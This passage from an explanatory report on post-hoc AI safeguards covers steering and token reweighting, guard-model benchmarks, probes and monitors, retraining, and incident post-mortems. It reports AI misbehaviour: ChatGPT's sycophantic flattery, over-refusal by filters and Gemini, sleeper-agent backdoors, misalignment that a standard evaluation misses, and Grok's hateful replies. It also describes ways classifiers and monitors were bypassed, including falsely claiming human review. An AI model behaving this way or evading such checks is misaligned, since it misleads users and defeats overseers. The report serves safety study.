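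The method needs correct answers for calibration. Mathematics problems come with them, but someone would have to judge 200 of the bank's conversations by hand, and more if customers' questions changed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models and narrow tasks, and have not tested safety goals such as resistance to jailbreaks.

Reweighting every token can cause another kind of harm. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied two earlier token-level methods, ARGS and Transfer Q*, to Qwen3 1.7B. It graded the answers with a separate reward model, whose scores can be negative and have no natural unit.

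| Method, applied at every token | Harmful requests | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −6.47 | 1.81 |
| ARGS | −3.51 | −9.57 |
| Transfer Q* | −4.52 | −2.94 |
| Hu and colleagues' trained value model | 16.25 | 5.53 |

Both earlier methods improved responses to harmful requests but made ordinary answers worse than no intervention. A team that tested only on harmful requests would have counted both as successes. Hu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to noisy guidance. ARGS, for example, applies a reward model made for complete answers to unfinished ones. Their own value model requires extra training to learn to estimate the final reward from a partial answer.

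Even with better guidance, the best results usually came from changing only 20% to 80% of the tokens. The system intervenes where the model is uncertain, which it measures by entropy:

entropy = −(sum over tokens of p × log p)

The best entropy threshold was usually around 1, so the system intervenes when several continuations are plausible and leaves a nearly certain choice alone. Entropy is about 0.1 when one token has a probability of 0.98 and another has 0.02, and about 1.1 when three tokens are equally likely. Intervening at random positions worked less well than choosing positions by entropy, which shows that the choice of tokens matters as well as their number. Concentrating on the first few tokens worked fairly well for safety but not for helpfulness, which fits the finding that refusals depend mostly on how an answer opens.

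With this method, the base versions of Qwen3 matched their fine-tuned counterparts on most tests. The Llama 3 base models matched theirs only on safety, because their writing was less fluent. These comparisons rely heavily on reward models, and the one that graded the answers comes from the same series, Skywork Reward V2, as the one that supplied the training scores. The two may share flaws that the value model learned to exploit. A check with GPT-4o found the same general trends, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

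### Filters in other languages and settings

Comparing filters is hard because developers test them on different data. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* states that no common standard exists. The company ran its own comparison on three open datasets, in partnership with NVIDIA. Researchers at the European Commission built a larger benchmark, GuardBench, from 40 datasets, five of them new, with tests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's own guard models took six of the benchmark's top ten places.

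GuardBench is better evidence than a developer's private test because an outside group chose the questions. But a high rank in five European languages is weak evidence of how a filter performs in other languages. A ranking on existing datasets also can't show how a filter would apply a customer's new policy.

*From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes a test closer to that situation. Native speakers evaluated how language models handled 120 pairs of refugee and asylum scenarios across five languages. Mozilla.ai then turned the recurring failures, such as unsafe referrals, into filter policies in English and Farsi. The filters scored responses differently depending on the language of the policy, even though the content was the same. They also often approved claims they could not check, such as whether an aid organisation existed.

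Mozilla.ai then had 35 conference participants compare filters that could search the web with filters that could not. The two kinds reached the same verdict 90% of the time, but they could both be wrong in the same way, so this doesn't show that search is unnecessary. GPT-5 Nano also made only 0.2 tool calls per run on average, compared with 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so there was little difference to measure in many of GPT-5 Nano's runs. In one case, the filter with search found a factual error that the other had missed and lowered the verdict from a pass to borderline. The participants picked their own scenarios, so the session is better for finding problems than for estimating how common they are.

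A filter can also change its decision because of text unrelated to the user's intent. Many assistants retrieve documents and place them beside the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding such documents made guard models reverse some decisions about the same question or answer. Instructing the guard models to ignore the documents reduced reversals for all five models that checked outputs but for only three of the five that checked inputs. In four of those five, it also made one type of reversal more common. The bank's assistant retrieves documents for many questions, so testing its filter on questions alone would not show how the filter behaves in use.

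All these tests use fixed requests that don't adapt to the filter. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that attackers who adapted to published defences could break most of them, including many that had looked nearly unbreakable in their original tests.

### Why a perfect probe can miss everything

In an early experiment, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave dangerously when a hidden trigger appeared. It built the probes from generic pairs of text, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by yes or no. The probes predicted when the models would misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99, although the pairs contained no information about the trigger or the behaviour. Deliberate training may leave a clearer trace than unplanned misbehaviour, so the result doesn't show that simple probes will work on ordinary models.

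*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* found a direction in the activations of Qwen2.5 Coder 32B that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version from the base model (AUROC of 1). The same direction failed as a monitor meant to warn before the model acts. It did not cross its threshold in any of 143 audited contexts. In another 342 cases, the model continued with an unsafe course of action and the monitor missed all of them.

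The two results are compatible because AUROC measures only ranking. Suppose texts from the fine-tuned model score 8 and 9 and texts from the base model score 1 and 2. The AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 5 separates the groups. If the monitor later gives a score of 3 before every unsafe action and 2 before every safe one, its AUROC is still 1, but it never raises an alarm at that threshold. The operator would need scores from real use to set a threshold that works.

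A probe may also learn a difference unrelated to harmfulness. If a developer takes all the harmful examples from a dataset where every text begins with "Task:", and all the harmless ones from ordinary chats, a probe can score perfectly by detecting that word. Removing the word or testing on harmful examples from another source would reveal the mistake, but testing on new examples from the same two sources would not.

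Some probes work on unfamiliar data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic text to recognise conversations that might lead to significant harm, and the probes generalised well to varied real-world data. Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, had to redesign their probes for long prompts.

Part of the difference is probably due to the tasks themselves. The text the model has already read shows whether a conversation is high-stakes, but a monitor that warns before an action has to predict what the model will do. Good results on the first task are therefore weak evidence for the second, even if both use the same kind of probe. An operator also needs to vary one condition at a time, such as length, language or source, to learn which changes the probe is robust to.

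### Retraining under the same tests

Experiments on retraining have found similar gaps between how models behave in the test and in other situations, so the failures so far are not strong evidence in favour of retraining.

To study when alignment training carries over, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas, although advising a person is quite a different task from acting. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

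So retraining can improve behaviour in situations unlike the training examples, which the prompting and steering experiments here did not show. Whether it does depends on what the model learns from, and a team that looked only at the test score could not have told which training would carry over to new situations. Anthropic's interpretability team is cautious about how well alignment training generalizes overall. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that it "often generalizes poorly".

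*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that retraining can hide harmful behaviour from a standard evaluation without removing it. The researchers took versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that had picked up broadly harmful behaviour from earlier fine-tuning and trained them on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers in the standard evaluation, but it still gave a substantial number when the researchers added a system prompt about coding, a context the standard evaluation didn't include.

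This is especially relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model and then adds its own system prompt. The model may do well on both the laboratory's tests and the company's if neither runs the fine-tuned model with that prompt, as customers will. The experiment began with models that were already misaligned, so it doesn't show how often ordinary alignment training leaves such a fault.

Retraining has side effects too. Lin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning Llama 13B on one set of instructions cut its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 42.5 to 30.3. Another set cut its score on a reasoning test from 36.9 to 2.8. They also found that the fine-tuned Llama 2 70B refused a harmless request for a twist in a murder mystery, an early example of the over-refusal that later affected filters and ALIGNBEAM. The models are old and the training sets fairly crude,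 so current retraining may do less damage.

Filters avoid this kind of damage, but steering and token-level reweighting do not. Those two methods change a model's behaviour as broadly as a small fine-tuning job might, so a company has little reason to test them less than it would a fine-tuned model.

### When the main model changes

URIAL's result went out of date within one model generation. On MT-Bench, Llama 2 70B with the URIAL prompt averaged only 0.09 points less than the fine-tuned version. For Llama 3 70B with the same prompt, the gap was 2.34 points. Meta's fine-tuning had improved, and the new base model also handled follow-up questions worse with the prompt than the old one had.

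The effect of the safety instructions for agents similarly depended on the model. A company that switched from DeepSeek V3.2 to GPT-5.2 Pro could lose the whole benefit even if it kept the same prompt.

A text filter's detection rate can change when the main model is replaced, even though the filter doesn't depend on that model's activations, because it still depends on how the model writes. A new model might give harmful advice in more technical language than the text used to develop the filter, or spread it over several answers. The false-alarm rate can also change if the new model attracts different users.

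A company that changes models can usually reuse its test cases, even if the old results no longer apply. It can run the same questions through the old and new systems, with and without the safeguard, to see whether the safeguard still makes a difference. The run without the safeguard shows whether the new model already behaves well on those questions. If it does, a good overall score isn't evidence that the safeguard works, and the company needs harder questions to find out.

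Some checks may become less informative even if a company repeats them for each model. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most capable models are getting harder to oversee. A monitor that did well on last year's model may therefore need a different kind of test as well as a rerun of the old one.

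## Incidents in which a quick change failed or was used as a repair

Experiments can show that an instruction makes a model's answers worse, but not how such an instruction reaches users or who notices the problem. Some companies explain this in post-mortems, accounts they publish after something goes wrong.

### Extra words in image prompts

In 2022 OpenAI changed how its image generator, DALL·E 2, handled prompts about people, after early users reported biased images. OpenAI had found that filtering the training images could create or amplify bias, and it called bias in the original data a difficult problem that it was still studying. The new technique worked outside the model and applied whenever a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender.

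OpenAI reported an internal test in which users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because it fits both a rise from 1% to 12% and a rise from 8% to 96%.

Users soon worked out the method. According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022), Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". The software had apparently added the word to the end of his prompt. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the system added a race and gender to such prompts, with weights based on the world's population. OpenAI kept the technique when it opened DALL·E 2 to more people. It declined to give New Scientist access to run its own tests.

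Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change a "sticking plaster" that only made the system seem less biased. She was right that the model had not changed, but people who asked for a firefighter did see a wider range of people, which was the stated aim. The published result covers only that aim, not the rate of side effects such as stray words on signs.

Google had a more serious failure in February 2024 with the Gemini app's feature for generating images of people. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explains that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on February 22, about three weeks after launch. Fox Business' *Google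 admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that historically inaccurate images spread widely online that week.

A prompt for a medieval English king does not specify a race, so a rule that only checks for missing details would treat it like a prompt for a firefighter. A test that only counted diverse images would score the resulting mistake as a success. Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, promised extensive testing before the feature returned but did not describe the tests Google ran before launch. He also did not say whether "tuned" meant retraining, rewriting prompts or both, so this is only tentatively an example of a failed post-hoc change.

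### Three changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on his social network X. In February 2025, someone at xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users found the instruction because xAI let them read the prompt, and the company removed it at once. xAI's chief engineer, Babuschkin, blamed a new employee and argued that "the system is working as it should", because the open prompt had exposed the problem (Fortune, 2025).

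At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that for a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. xAI reversed the edit. It had a review process for prompt changes, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that this process "was circumvented". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised extra checks, a public record of its prompts on GitHub and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

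Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to other code brought obsolete instructions back into use. Staff noticed the bad answers the next morning, but xAI didn't disable Grok until 16 hours after the update, at about 3 p.m., so the response took at least three hours.

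xAI then looked for the cause with ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking how the answers change. It identified three lines. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third asked it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, xAI found, these lines led Grok to match the earlier posts instead of refusing. The company deleted the obsolete code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

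The safeguards xAI promised in May might not have prevented this. People reviewing prompt edits can easily miss an update elsewhere that reactivates old text. In its explanation, the company doesn't mention testing the update on sample conversations before it went live.

The prompt may also have been only part of the cause. On July 12, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that xAI publishes little about Grok's training, so outsiders can't separate the two causes. Safety instructions for agents have had uneven results, which suggests that the same three lines might have done much less harm in another model.

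### A prompt that passed weeks of tests

Anthropic missed a fault in a prompt change to Claude Code, its programming tool, despite testing the change for weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write long answers, so Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. Anthropic released the instruction with the model on April 16, 2026.

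Users were already complaining that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, which had received the same instruction. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

A drop of this size is hard to detect. If a model completes 80% of coding tasks and a bad instruction lowers that to 77%, a team would need to run about 2,900 separate tasks with each version to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number.

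Two other changes made the complaints harder to interpret. From March 4 to April 7, Claude Code used less reasoning by default, a setting Anthropic had chosen to reduce delays. From March 26 to April 10, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

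Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release changes that might make the model less capable. Companies also need to check that a removal has worked. InfoQ (2026) reports that one Reddit user still found the instruction in the prompt after Anthropic had announced its removal. One user's report is weak evidence, but anyone with access to the prompt can quickly check such a claim.

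### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model, GPT-4o, and made it sycophantic. The retrained model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the testing in unusual detail.

Before release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable test results, and it released the model.

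The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and one change in training had been to reward answers that got a thumbs-up from users. If people like flattery, both the training and the test will favour it. The experts' informal "vibe checks", a method product teams often rely on, were more accurate here than the formal measurements because the experts considered more than whether users were pleased.

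OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night staff edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt edit was faster than the rollback by only about a day, because OpenAI had kept the old weights.

The system prompt may also have contributed to the problem. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. That message told ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and preference, much like one of the lines that xAI later blamed for Grok's behaviour. OpenAI's longer post-mortem attributes the problem more to the training rewards. It gives no results for the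 new model with the old prompt, or the old model with the new prompt, so it is unknown how much the prompt and the rewards each contributed.

A lasting repair took longer, arriving with GPT-5 101 days after the rollback began. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that system prompts are easy to modify but have a more limited effect than further training. To train GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model. Early measurements on real traffic found 69% less sycophancy for free users and 75% less for paid users. The traffic figures are the stronger evidence, because a model trained to lower a score may do so without improving as much in actual conversations.

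This sequence fits the timing explanation, in which a prompt covers the period until the next training run. In a less serious example, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures more and more often, starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of this to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses. The habit also spread to answers without that personality.

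OpenAI removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. They therefore gave Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, an instruction that begins "Never talk about goblins", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. The instruction suppressed a habit that came from training, and only further training could remove that habit from the model.

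Developers can sometimes update the model itself quickly enough that they don't need such a patch. On October 3, 2025, 57 days after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

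### Restrictions on Grok's image editing

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. According to Computer Weekly, AI Forensics separately studied posts from December 25 to January 1 and found that 53% of the images it examined showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

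X should have assessed this risk in advance. EU law requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create, yet Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

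X introduced the restrictions only after public pressure. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on January 12. By January 15, X had announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. DW reports that X would also block users from generating such images where they are illegal, and would let only paying subscribers create or edit images. Limiting access to subscribers makes users easier to identify but doesn't change what Grok can produce.

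Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test by nine reporters after the restrictions were announced. Grok still generated some sexualised images, even when the reporters said the people shown had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* notes, however, that the public account had stopped producing them in such large numbers. The restrictions seem to have reduced the most visible harm but left gaps in the chatbot. The reporters chose their own prompts, so their results show that the gaps existed but not how often ordinary users found them.

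Later reports suggest the problem continued, though the evidence is less direct. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on the Grok platform, some of which could predate the restrictions. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the British MP Jess Asato asked the court in July to order xAI to build permanent safeguards. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in mid-October, nine months after it began.

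### Easy changes make both errors and repairs faster

The table compares the incidents for which the timing is reasonably clear.

| Incident | Checks before release | How the problem came to light | Time before the main repair | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini images, 2024 | None described | Widely shared images | About three weeks | Google paused images of people |
| Grok, May 2025 | A review, which someone bypassed | Strange public replies | A few hours | xAI reversed the edit |
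| Grok, July 2025 | None described | Staff saw bad replies | 16 hours | xAI disabled Grok, then removed the instructions |
| Claude Code prompt, 2026 | Several weeks of internal tests | User complaints, then ablations | Four days | Anthropic removed the instruction |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 (retraining) | Fixed tests, expert testers and an A/B test | User feedback and internal monitoring | About five days, with a prompt edit after three | OpenAI restored the old model |
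| Grok image editing, 2025–26 | Risk reports that left out Grok | Public images and outside research | At least three weeks | X restricted image editing |

A system prompt applies to every conversation in a product, so OpenAI could reduce ChatGPT's sycophancy in one night, but one edit to Grok's prompt could also affect unrelated conversations within hours. Retraining a model takes longer, which gives developers more time to notice a problem before release. But once it is ready, a retrained model can also reach users quickly. OpenAI's retrained model reached all ChatGPT users in two days, at a time when 500 million people used the product each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

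Gradual release limits the damage from an error. The number of affected answers is roughly:

answers per hour × share of traffic × hours live

A faulty prompt that reaches all users for 16 hours does as much damage as one that reaches 1% of users for about 67 days. If xAI had first tried its July update on 1% of traffic, it could have found the problem while far fewer people saw the replies. But releasing a repair the same way would leave 99% of users with the faulty version while the company watched the results.

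Companies can avoid part of this conflict by letting staff restore the last complete working version immediately, while requiring tests and a gradual release for any new wording. Restoring the complete version matters because individual old instructions may not be safe in a newer system, as xAI discovered in July.

Gradual release also depends on measuring the right thing. OpenAI's A/B test was a limited release, and its results encouraged the company to go ahead. Anthropic had weeks to find the fault in its prompt, but its first tests didn't include the one that later showed the drop. More time would not have helped much in either case without a different test.

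### Why incidents can't give a failure rate

These cases can't show whether quick changes fail more often than retraining, because nobody outside the companies knows how many changes of each kind they make. Suppose a company edits its prompts 1,000 times a year and retrains its model ten times. If five edits and one retraining cause public incidents, a list of incidents would contain five times as many prompt failures as retraining failures, even though the failure rate would be 0.5% for prompt edits and 10% for retraining.

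Companies rarely write post-mortems of successful changes and have little reason to announce most small repairs, although Anthropic's system card does mention the prompt edit that largely fixed Fable 5's handling of conversations about self-harm. Failures are also more likely to become known when they are public and easy to recognise. Anyone on X could see Grok praising Hitler, but a bank's assistant could give slightly worse advice in private for months without any news coverage.

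The explanations also come from the companies, and a company under criticism may prefer to blame a prompt because it can announce a fix the same day. OpenAI's admission that it overrode its expert testers is more credible than most such statements because it reflects badly on the company's decision.

Outsiders could get part of the missing count from Grok's public prompt record by comparing the number of recorded edits with the number of known failures. They would still miss changes made elsewhere in the software, such as the July update that brought the old instructions back.

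## What safety frameworks and codes require before a safeguard is relied on

Some developers have written frameworks that make a model's release depend on the safeguards around it, and the EU has a code of practice with similar aims. These documents show whether rules push companies towards post-hoc safeguards and how much evidence companies need before relying on those safeguards.

### Rules that lead to filters

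According to a 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, its members' safety frameworks typically have two stages. A developer first tests whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help with making biological weapons. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A rule of this kind led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with filters.

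Such a rule requires protection but doesn't name a method, so a developer could try to meet it by retraining. But according to the Forum, training a model to refuse leaves its dangerous abilities in place, and a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the training. The Forum adds that the field lacks reliable ways to assess how well alignment training works. Developers can test a filter separately and measure its errors, so a framework that requires evidence favours filters, even when they take longer to build than a prompt.

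According to the Forum, developers "currently rely more heavily on post-deployment mitigations" than on experimental ways of limiting what a model knows, such as making it unlearn dangerous facts. The Forum says developers can implement and assess these mitigations more reliably. This comparison doesn't show that developers rely more on filters than on refusal training, which the Forum also describes as common. Developers usually combine several layers of safeguards.

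The Forum is frank about the weaknesses of each way of checking a model's inputs and outputs.

| Method | Main advantage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| General model with a prompt | Simple to set up and customise | Costs and delays grow with traffic, and users can split a harmful request into harmless-looking steps |
| Dedicated classifier | Usually cheaper and faster to run than a prompted model | Takes longer to develop than a probe |
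| Probe | Needs little computation and may detect harm that the text doesn't show | Generally needs retraining for each new version of the main model |
| Fixed rules | Fast and consistent | Miss harm that depends on context |
| Human review | Better at ambiguous cases | Slow, hard to scale and intrusive for users |

The Forum's list does not include steering vectors or reweighted sampling. The closest entry is a research direction that uses knowledge of a model's internals to make more targeted safety changes. The absence of both methods fits the case histories, in which neither had a clearly documented use in a product.

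Developers test safeguards both separately and together, because the combined failure rate can be very different from what the separate results suggest. Suppose a model answers 20% of disguised harmful requests and its filter misses 10% of such requests. If the failures are independent, 2% of the requests get through. If the model answers every request the filter misses, 10% get through. The Forum adds that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have. Its report describes what developers "may" do but sets no maximum error rate or minimum amount of testing.

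### The EU's code of practice

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers to set acceptable levels of risk before deployment and to take appropriate and proportionate measures where possible, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Some of the product teams in the interview studies had not set acceptable risk levels in advance.

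Companies that sign the code must also send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary. They have to report serious incidents too, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

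The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" doesn't specify a miss rate or a number of red-teaming hours, so a developer has to argue that its safeguards are good enough, and the AI Office needs the expertise to judge the argument.

The chairs' statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the Act itself requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A company that refuses to sign the code must therefore meet that duty in some other way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard that may influence expectations outside the EU.

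The code does not seem to have prompted companies to start using filters, since the Commission released it on July 10, 2025, seven weeks after Anthropic launched Opus 4 with its filters. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with safety measures that leading companies had already adopted voluntarily. The code may still have encouraged companies to act early, because they could read the drafts. It also gives signatories a reason to keep safeguards that competition makes inconvenient.

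### Anthropic's standard for its own filters

Anthropic's commitments are more specific than the code's general terms, but the company both sets the standard and decides whether it has met it. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse met the standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The public version omits sensitive details, so outsiders can assess only part of the argument.

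In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promises to keep these protections at least as rigorous as they are now, though it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" because attackers adapt. This caveat is realistic, but it makes the commitment mostly about effort, so a filter could stop fewer attacks next year without Anthropic breaking its promise.

Anthropic can also change its own standard. Its threshold for help with novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks its models may significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. The old wording might have required stronger safeguards for the same models.

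In a more basic failure, the filters checked nothing from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access through outside vendors and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Testing a filter's accuracy can't reveal this kind of fault, because the text never reaches the filter.

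Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the transcripts for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 flagged the right transcripts. Anthropic concluded that other, similar gaps were now more likely.

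### Who checks from outside

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, while this gap was still open. It rated the risk in question as very low and later raised the rating to low. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, can demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so by mid-August, according to The Next Web.

Some outsiders review Anthropic's work, with different degrees of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the August report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions. The reviewers worked only from the report, and a review of this kind can find weak arguments but is unlikely to discover that a filter is switched off.

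Government testers from the US and the UK AI Security Institute examined Anthropic's classifiers more directly, before and after deployment. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes one weakness they found in an early version, which let an attacker get past it by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the text. Anthropic fixed the flaw. This was adaptive testing by people outside the company, though Anthropic describes the results only in general terms.

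Anthropic has since given METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Reviewers with that much access might be able to check both how well a filter works and where it runs.

### An automated system that attacks the filters

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that attacks its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives a target date of January 1, 2027 and describes the company's confidence as moderate. Anthropic wanted to prepare for attackers more capable than the bounty participants, including teams working for governments.

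Anthropic compared the automated system's result with the best human submission for each of 24 combinations of eight questions from the bounty and three generations of the biological weapons filters. The system won 23 times and tied once. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. Anthropic declared the goal complete on October 6, almost three months early.

The best submission from a large group is a demanding benchmark, and Anthropic had announced the general form of the test in advance. But Anthropic also ran the comparison, judged the result, and has not yet published the details. The 24 results are not independent, because they reuse the same eight questions. The published comparison covers only biological weapons, although the goal included chemical ones. Beating bounty participants also doesn't show that the system can match a well-funded government team.

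A system that succeeds here is also good at breaking the filters. If it can outdo the best participants in two days, their earlier failures to break a filter were weaker evidence of the filter's strength than they seemed. Anthropic benefits because it can find and fix weaknesses before real attackers use them.

Whether validation can keep up depends mostly on how fast the tests run. Anthropic changed one of Fable 5's filters within two days of launch, too quickly for a bounty lasting weeks to test the change. An automated attack can run in that time, so even an urgent revision could get a serious test. Measuring false alarms would still require separate tests on ordinary traffic.

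### Models waiting for their filters

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

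Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also announced a training delay that, unlike the pause on releases, does not depend on the filters. Some news reports conflated the two. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.

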